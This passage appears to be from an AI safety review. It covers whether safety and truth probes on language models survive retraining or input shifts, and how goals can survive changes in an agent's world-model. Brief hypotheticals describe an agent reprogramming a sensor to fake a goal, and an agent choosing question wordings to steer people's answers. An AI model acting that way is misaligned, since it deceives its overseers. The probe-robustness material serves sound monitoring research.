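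*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) seems at first to contradict Duan. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. This is far more training than Duan's adapters involved, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

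The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A 30-degree rotation alone would leave an old probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups, lowering an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, so part of the rotation must have been in directions that don't affect the old probes' output.

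Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a computer process and killing a person. Duan's most durable probe, which had large drops in only 8% of cases, also used XSTest. So the two studies roughly agree where they overlap, and the choice of event explains some of the difference between them, though it can't explain all of it. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes on the small network Qwen2.5-3B lost about 0.08 to 0.10 of AUC after refusal training. Probes that used each input's similarity to a fixed set of reference texts lost less than 0.05.

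Dictionaries of features also vary in how well they transfer to a changed model. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test in which an autoencoder dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself. For an early Gemma model, the dictionary trained on the base version did poorly.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results, can leave activations almost unchanged, as Tsatsos found in a preliminary check of some networks. But small changes can accumulate over training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of training on code. Each test prompt assigned tasks to several names and then asked for the task of one of them. The old probe's accuracy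 in reading the correct task from the activations fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a new probe reached only 0.792. Retraining the probe therefore recovered about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's work.

### Are the probabilities still right?

Few of these studies test calibration, and the existing evidence is discouraging. Tsatsos looked at harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original probes gave 29% to 42% of them a probability above one half of being unsafe. When he applied the same probes to the reasoning models, the range rose to 38% to 68%. The AUC barely changed because the probes still ranked requests about as well as before, but their scores had shifted upwards. Someone who blocked every request above one half would have turned away many more harmless ones, an increase that the AUC does not measure.

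Changing the inputs caused larger errors than changing the network. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, but the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic requests from another collection.

Duan reports that no failed probe needed its scores recalibrated, but this is only weak evidence that the probabilities were right. He counted a probe as repaired when it regained enough AUC, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC.

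Label shift, as in the warehouse that stocked more oil, also makes probes miscalibrated. Suppose a probe was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and correctly gives one request a 90% chance of being harmful. If only one request in a hundred is harmful in real use, the correct probability for that request is about 8%.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe can read information from a network that has no influence on what the network does. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example from the language model Pythia-1.4B. At the end of training, a probe could recover the right task in 95% of the cases where the model gave the wrong one, compared with 17% for guessing among the tasks in the prompt. The event easily passes the new-probe test even though the model's answer doesn't follow it.

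They warn against concluding that the information never reaches the output. Suppose a network gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It always answers A, even when B is right, but anyone who looks at B's score can tell which answer is correct. The information is lost only at the last step, when the network picks the higher score.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations and seeing what happens, which is called steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the answer that the probe had read. Early in training, this corrected 3 of 324 wrong answers. At the end of training, it corrected 174 of 271, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. Pushing in the probe's direction had clearly become effective, but the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on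 that direction without steering.

Steering directions keep some of their effect after retraining. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took directions that improve a network's performance at mathematics and moved them between related networks. When base models in three families received directions trained on their instruction-following versions, they got between 28% and 38% of the improvement that their own directions gave. The paper calls most such gains non-trivial. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) took directions that represent an instruction from fully trained models and added them to the base models. In three base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same directions produced in the trained versions, though the OLMo base models did less well. Both results partly pass the use test, but a direction that keeps only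 some of its effect could still work poorly for a goal that needs all of it.

### Truth in new settings

Researchers have studied the effect of changing a fixed network's inputs most closely for probes that separate true statements from false ones. Probes transfer surprisingly well to new topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that were trained on number comparisons, such as which of two numbers is larger, and tested on Spanish-to-English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. A classifier that saw only the wording got 49%, so the probes weren't relying on telltale words. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested a probe that predicts which of four answers a network will give, training it on one set of exam questions and applying it to a harder set. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe was 67.77% accurate unchanged and 67.78% accurate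 after further training on 19 of the new questions. Both results pass the old-probe test, although 19 questions are too few to show how much a properly retrained probe would gain.

A small change in grammar can reduce a probe's accuracy more than a change of topic. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on versions with "not". In layers 4 to 10, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if those layers recorded only whether two things belong together, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would get the same high score. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms. A probe's failure on new statements can be misleading, since reversing the scores of the early-layer probes would make them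 almost perfect on the negated statements.

Truth probes also get worse when the format of the text changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found this for every probing method and model family it tested when the same statements appeared in different wording or layout, even for models that usually answered the questions correctly. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes on two 8-billion-parameter models failed when a lie came before the end of a slightly longer prompt. Adding a fixed phrase at the end of every prompt helped a great deal. But the probes also needed a new constant b for each format, so their probabilities did not carry over to a new format even when the direction still worked.

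Some failures may mean that "true" covers several events. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a network says what the user wants to hear, did not transfer to those types. Probes trained on another type of lying scored 0.28, well below chance. Transfer between sycophancy and the other types was better in base models than in chat models, so chat training seems to have made their representations less similar. The paper notes that a direction common to all types could still exist, and a probe trained on a mixture of them might find it.

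A single conversation can change a representation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a probe classifies as factual at the start of a conversation can be classified as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This affects statements related to the conversation, while general facts mostly keep their classification. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. The old-probe and use tests both fail here without any retraining.

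### Which events last, and how to notice when one doesn't

Broad distinctions that are visible in the input tend to last. After new training, a new probe can usually still detect whether a request is unsafe, what a text is about, and whether a plain statement is true, and an old probe often can too. Fine details last less well, as the probes for personal information and the shrinking overlap between images and captions suggest. The same is true of events that the new training deals with directly and events about the network's own honesty. These last two groups include many of the events that people most want to monitor.

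A failing probe still gives probabilities, and they may look reasonable. The most reliable check is to keep a set of labelled cases, run the old probe on them after every change, and train a new probe for comparison. If only the old probe fails, the representation has probably moved, and a map or a new probe will fix the problem. If both fail, the network may have lost the event, or it may now represent the event in a way that a linear probe can't read.

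If the harmful requests among the labelled cases contain alarming words and the harmless ones don't, a probe that has come to detect only the words will pass. Tsatsos therefore ran a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On the other collection its AUC was 0.64 and the weakest probe's was only 0.67, so that probe was detecting little more than the wording.

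Calibration has to be checked separately from AUC, by counting outcomes. Among 100 cases to which a probe gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 should be positive, give or take 4. If only 60 are, the probabilities are wrong whatever the AUC is. The only direct way to check whether the network still uses the feature is to change the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes as it did before.

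Signals that take less work to obtain are less dependable. The angle of rotation did not predict how well Tsatsos's probes worked, and a close match between two networks' activations did not predict whether a translated probe would work. Duan had more success using facts available before the update, such as the property, the layer and the type of training, to predict which probes would fail. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, his method caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler rules did. He recommends it for deciding what to check first, because a probe it ranks as safe may still have failed.

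## Can a goal be safely tied to the events that survive?

A designer who knows which events will survive a change of model could state an agent's goal in terms of those events alone. The agent could then replace its model of physics and still know what to aim for. This requires a theory that assigns values to events, because Savage's theory starts from the values of complete outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed such a theory in the 1960s.

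### Values without complete worlds

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, every event has a probability and a desirability, a number for how good it would be to learn that the event is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a jar of water is worth 10 and a jar of oil or an empty jar is worth 0. In the old model, "water or oil" has a desirability of (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.8 = 6.25. Savage's theory would give the same number, but would derive it from the values of the states. Jeffrey and Bolker don't need states. They start with the desirabilities of all events and require only that they fit together by this averaging rule. Their axioms assume that any event can be split further, so there is no most detailed description of the world for a new theory to replace.

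Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". On that view, utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe, so the function has to determine from the positions of quarks whether anything is beautiful or conscious. If the agent adopted a new physics, the function would lose its inputs. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an event about chairs has the same standing as an event about quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. An agent that values the event about chairs can therefore change its theory of quarks without losing the event or its desirability.

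The averaging rule also limits how a refinement can change desirabilities. Suppose water, with probability 0.5 and desirability 10, splits into ordinary water (0.48) and heavy water (0.02), which is worth nothing to the jar's owner. If "water" stays at 10, ordinary water must be worth 5/0.48, or about 10.4. If ordinary water is worth exactly 10, "water" falls to 9.6. The rule allows both. The first makes sense if the owner had learned from experience what a typical batch of water was worth, and the second if the owner had been thinking only of ordinary water. So whether an old event should keep its desirability depends on where the original number came from, as it did for probability when awareness grew.

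### Demski's button and Kosoy's reply

In Demski's second argument, an agent gets a utility of 10 if it pushes a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A program that searches a complete history for the push will run forever if there isn't one, so no program can compute this utility from complete histories. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that it will ever push. Suppose it gives the first push a probability of 1/4 on day one, 1/8 on day two, 1/16 on day three and so on, which leaves 1/2 for "never". Its expected utility is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a push and −6 after two. Pushing at once is worth 10, so the agent pushes.

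In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of agents, agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem but found only a "hint of a solution" in his framework. A complete solution would have to specify the language that describes the events, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also found a case where the desirabilities are no easier to compute than the utility. In it, the agent pushes the button on day n if a randomly chosen program stops after n steps. This is easy to simulate day by day, but the probability that the agent ever pushes the button equals the probability that a random program eventually stops, a number called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

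Demski hopes to fill the gaps with logical induction, though Kosoy remained unconvinced. Logical induction gives probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them. Demski admits that if delay had some benefit, an agent using this method could put off the push forever while always believing that it would push eventually.

Her complaint about the missing language matters more here than the one about computability. An agent can use the averaging rule to show that a set of desirabilities is inconsistent, but it still needs a link between the old and new models to determine which new event should inherit an old desirability.

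### Values attached to computations

Kosoy also denies that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. Her alternative, presented with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is to define them over the computations that the universe carries out. Theories of physics differ on what exists, but they can all describe a universe that carries out a given computation, so a goal about computations can be stated in the same terms in every theory.

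Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with every combination of answers that the relevant computations might have and keeps those consistent with the physical history of the universe. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains this with 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every remaining combination, the universe has carried out the calculation. If it is 16 in some and 42 in others, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

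A procedure called the bridge transform extends this to uncertain beliefs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The lower of the two probabilities is 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". These add up to 0.3, which is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running at all.

To build a diamond-maker, a designer would choose a theory of physics that defines diamond and assign value to the computations that simulate a diamond-filled world under that theory. If the agent later adopts different physics, it checks whether the universe still runs those computations under the new physics. A classical and a quantum definition of diamond might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel consider the choice between them a matter of definition. They don't yet know what to do if the chosen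 theory is random.

They also explain why they didn't attach a link to each physical theory. Agents of this kind favour simple hypotheses. Once a hypothesis contains a translation from quantum fields to paperclips, it takes few extra words to add that a constant of nature will double if all paperclips turn red, so the agent would give such hypotheses far too much probability. This is a problem for any goal tied to the world through such a link, including one that refers only to stable events.

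The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns the agent's beliefs. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says she and her colleagues developed the approach for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions and picks the action with the highest worst-case expected value. If its set contained every probability of water from 0.47 to 0.55, it would value the jar at 4.7.

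### More computations, never worse

The original bridge transform can establish that a computation runs but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the universe might reveal it on a smaller scale. The goal must therefore obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself never does harm, because only the best-off copy counts. An agent that cares about other things must treat the destruction of everything it values as the worst outcome, even though most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing.

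Kosoy and Appel expect an agent with this restriction to choose well for people in most situations. It would go wrong if it had to choose between total destruction and something worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some of them were bad. They warn that they may have overlooked other failures. Reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, Kosoy still considered the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to it.

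*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a new transform that starts from the solutions in which the fewest computations run. An agent can now conclude that a program isn't running. However, narrowing the agent's beliefs can add possibilities that it had previously excluded. For example, suppose a program has two possible outputs and the physical world has one possible state. An agent with no idea what the output is concludes that nothing physical depends on it, but an agent that starts out certain of the output concludes that the program runs. The theory also lacks proofs that such an agent can learn from experience, which the post calls the theory's biggest remaining gap.

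The framework preserves a goal's meaning better than its probabilities. The goal's terms are the same under every physical theory. But in the original version, an agent that merely describes the same world in finer detail may find more computations in it, which raises its estimate of how good things are. Kosoy and Appel prove that this can't happen if the added detail depends on the computations only through the coarser description. In other cases, redescription alone could change the agent's decision.

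### What the jar is worth now

"Water or oil" is a stable event with probability 0.8 in both models of the jar. In the new model, ordinary and heavy water together have probability 0.47, the emulsion has 0.08 and pure oil has 0.25. Ordinary water is worth 10 and oil is worth 0. If heavy water is also worth 10 and an emulsion is worth v, the desirability of "water or oil" is (0.47 × 10 + 0.08 × v) / 0.8.

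| Value of an emulsion | Desirability of "water or oil" |
| --- | --- |
| 0, the same as oil | 5.875 |
| 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 6.375 |
| 10, the same as water | 6.875 |

The event has kept its meaning and probability, but its old desirability of 6.25 is right only if an emulsion is worth 3.75. Suppose the owner hears liquid in the jar and can swap the jar for something worth 6. The owner should keep the jar if an emulsion counts as water and swap it if an emulsion counts as oil.

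In the flow between the two models, 0.03 of the emulsion's 0.08 probability came from water, so the emulsion could be assigned three-eighths of water's value, or 3.75. If every new state's value is an average of old values weighted in this way, every stable event keeps its desirability, because all the probability that flows into its counterpart comes from the event itself. De Blanc's method also assigns utilities by averaging. But the calculation uses no information about what emulsions are good for, so it gives 3.75 whether the owner wants to drink the contents or has a machine that can separate them.

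The stable event is still useful when nobody has settled the question. Emulsions make up a tenth of the jars that hold a liquid, so uncertainty about their value can change the desirability of "water or oil" by at most 1. The owner should keep the jar if the alternative is worth less than 5.875 and swap it if the alternative is worth more than 6.875. The owner needs to make a decision about emulsions only if the alternative's value is between the two.

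### Coarse events and the agent's own actions

That limit holds only while emulsions stay rare, and an agent can change how common they are. Suppose the agent can fill the jar from a tap or from a mixing machine. In the old model, the machine produces water half the time and oil the other half, while in the new model it always produces an emulsion.

| Action | Probability of a liquid, both models | Value of the jar, old model | Value of the jar, new model |
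| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| leave it alone | 0.8 | 5 | 4.7 to 5.5 |
| pour the contents away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fill it from the tap | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| fill it from the machine | 1 | 5 | 0 to 10 |

The probability of "the jar holds a liquid" varies from row to row, as it should. If a designer required the agent to keep that probability at 0.8, the agent would have to avoid both filling the jar and emptying it. The designer should instead require the two models to agree about the event given each action, and here they do. But the tap and the machine are equally likely to produce a liquid, so an agent whose goal mentions only "liquid" and "empty" has no reason to prefer the tap. If oil were cheaper than water, the agent would fill every jar with oil.

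The most damaging objection to the proposal is that people rarely care about the events that survive most easily. Happiness, for example, usually comes with smiling, saying that one is happy and certain chemicals in the brain. A better model may reveal cases where some of these occur without the others, just as the emulsion contained water but was not free of oil. When many events are linked in this way, there may be no informative event left to tie a goal to.

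One reply is to use stable events as limits on the agent's behaviour rather than as its whole goal. For example, "Never leave the jar empty" can be applied in both models, whatever value emulsions have. Another reply is to accept imperfect counterparts, such as "ordinary or heavy water" for the old "water". Since the error depends on what the agent does, the agent would have to recalculate the error for each action and stop when it became too large.

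The meaning of "given each action" also matters. Suppose 90% of jars with blue caps hold water, because careful owners mark their water that way. Learning that a jar has a blue cap is good news, with a desirability of 9. Jeffrey's theory treats acts as events and recommends the most desirable one, so it seems to recommend putting a blue cap on any jar. Critics object that only the effects of an act should count, and a cap has no effect on the contents. Jeffrey's defenders answer that an agent fitting a cap for this reason knows that the cap it fits is not evidence of water, so for that agent the probability of water stays at 0.5. Both sides would reject a goal that used the 90% figure, even though two models could agree on it exactly.

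### Readings that survive and can be faked

Events about sensor readings survive unusually well, but an agent can fake them, as the diamond-maker could with its webcam. If a machine prints the name of the liquid in each jar, two models that predict the same printouts give "the printout reads 'water'" the same probability after each action. One of these actions is reprogramming the printer, which makes the event certain without changing what is in the jar. An agent that pursues the event may do just that, even though the event passes every test of survival.

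Adding more sensors helps only if the agent can't reach them all. The theorem on natural latents doesn't solve this problem. If the agent rewrites both reports on a jar, the reports still agree, and the concept they determine is still "water".

A goal about the jar's contents avoids the problem, because the agent can predict that reprogramming the printer won't put water in the jar. Demski stresses that preferences can concern things nobody observes. But "the jar holds water" is the event that did not survive the discovery of emulsions. Designers therefore face a trade-off between events near the sensors, which are stable but easy to fake, and events further away, which are harder to fake but depend more on the theory.

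In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong suggests that the trade-off may be less severe than it looks. If a program learns its goal from videos of happy people, "produce such videos" will always be the leading explanation, because it fits the training data perfectly. But any good model of the world also includes people outside the videos who are sometimes happy. A goal about their happiness fits the data a little less well, but far better than one about stock prices. If the designers can rule out the first explanation, the next best one may be close to what they wanted. Armstrong believes this strongly but says he hasn't proved it.

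### Extending a concept with human help

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept past a change that breaks it, without requiring the concept to stay the same. The agent looks for places where features that used to occur together no longer do, works out several candidate goals that fit the old cases, and then asks people or acts cautiously.

His group tested the first steps on pictures of faces. In training, smiling faces had "happy" written on them and the others had "sad". Given smiling faces with "sad" written on them, the program had to produce two candidates, one that sorted by expression and one that sorted by text. Similar work on digits showed how a program can keep the list of candidates short. Images of one 0 above another had one label, and images of one 1 above another had a second. People see two possible rules here, one for the top digit and one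 for the bottom, but a rule based on any single curve in either digit would also fit. New images with a 0 above a 1 show that the top and bottom can vary separately, even without labels. If the new images had mixed the left and right halves of digits, they would have suggested different candidates.

An old concept can have several successors or none. Armstrong told AXRP that the older concept of temperature has at least two, the physicist's definition and the feeling of heat, while the ancient Greek elements have no real successor. He thinks physics may be too hopeful an example, because its older concepts often turn out to be approximations of a simpler underlying theory. Human values may have no such theory behind them. But he is encouraged by moral history, where people extended the statement that "all men are created equal" until it supported votes for women.

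If several candidates remain, the agent can combine them so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and each hour can produce either two units for one candidate or one unit for another. If it maximized the total units, it would spend all ten hours on the first. If it maximized the sum of the logarithms, it would spend five hours on each, producing ten units for the first and five for the second.

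The cautious mixture fails when the candidate extrapolations are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance. Under one extrapolation they always will, and under another they will want a low balance once a certain record of transactions reaches a given length. After that point, anything good under one extrapolation is bad under the other. Armstrong replied that the agent should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hints at it. He described the mixture as a placeholder for a better method.

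Asking people is a better solution when the stakes justify it, and the agent can estimate when they do. Suppose it thinks an emulsion is equally likely to count as water or as oil. For the jar of unknown liquid and the offer worth 6, learning the answer would improve its expected result from 6.375 to about 6.44, so it should ask only if asking has almost no downside. For a jar from the mixing machine and an offer worth 4, the answer would raise the expected result from 5 to 7. However, a sufficiently capable agent could predict how people would respond to different wordings and choose the one that would give it the easiest goal to achieve, in which case their answers would no longer be independent evidence about the goal.

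Armstrong says that theory hasn't settled whether the approach can work, and that experiments will be needed to find out. He also says that his formalism of generalised models can describe any change of ontology but may be useful only as an aid to thinking.

### Fixing the terms in advance

Some researchers would avoid translation by writing the goal entirely in mathematics, with no terms from any learned model. The goal might be to follow the output of a specified calculation of what certain people would conclude after long reflection. No discovery in physics can change what a calculation means, so the goal keeps its meaning.

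A goal defined by a calculation still has to connect to the world. A calculation about people's reflections needs data that identifies those people, and the designers have to be right that the data does so. The agent may also be unable to finish the calculation. It then has to act on a guess about the result, and a change of model can alter that guess as easily as any other probability. The agent's opinion of what the goal requires can therefore change even though the goal's meaning does not.

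Another reply is that a well-designed agent would never have an ontological crisis. If its designers state its goal and its initial probabilities in the same terms, it will always use those terms, and will either explain each new observation with them or become increasingly confused. Suppose an agent can only ever describe jars as water, oil or empty. If it is shown an emulsion, it might settle on a 60% chance of water and value the jar at 6. Its goal still applies, but it can't predict that the liquid will separate if left to stand, or represent the question of what an emulsion is worth.

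With richer terms, such an agent could describe emulsions as arrangements of simpler things and predict them correctly. But this moves the problem from the agent to its designers, who would have to define water once in terms of those simpler things, without the agent's discoveries and before anyone knew which arrangements mattered. The approach also suits only agents whose goal and beliefs the designers write down, because a network that learns its own representations has no fixed vocabulary in which to state a goal.

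### Working from what people believe

The people who praised the simulated robot hand were scoring what they thought it had done. Lang and Forré express the difference between such a score and the true value with two sums that use the same personal values:

true value = Σ (actual strength of a feature) × (how much the person values it)

feedback = Σ (strength the person believes it has) × (how much the person values it).

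Lang and Forré, like Demski, avoid complete worlds. Earlier work treated a person's belief as a probability distribution over whole sequences of states, but they consider it unrealistic that anyone thinks this way. Their features are closer to events that people can consider. A person may be unable to check some of these features, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct, but can still value them.

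Designers can't list all of a person's features, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A substitute model of someone's beliefs covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity about the value of any possible situation, the program can use it in place of the true model. They propose building substitutes from the internal features of large pretrained networks, because researchers can often translate those features into human terms with a linear formula. This is a weaker requirement than tying a goal to one numbered feature, since two feature dictionaries that share only 30% of their entries could both cover the same person's beliefs if each contains enough to express them.

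Lang and Forré assume that the person's features have a true strength in every possible situation, even one that the person couldn't assess, but this may not hold for the emulsion. Suppose the program's features include litres of emulsion, while the owner's are litres of water and litres of oil. The translation has to specify how much water a litre of emulsion counts as. If it counts as half a litre, an emulsion is worth 5, and if it counts as none, it is worth 0. For an owner who has never thought about emulsions, there may be no true strength. The developers could explain what an emulsion is and ask, but the owner's reply might be a new decision about what to value, which no record of earlier feedback could have revealed.
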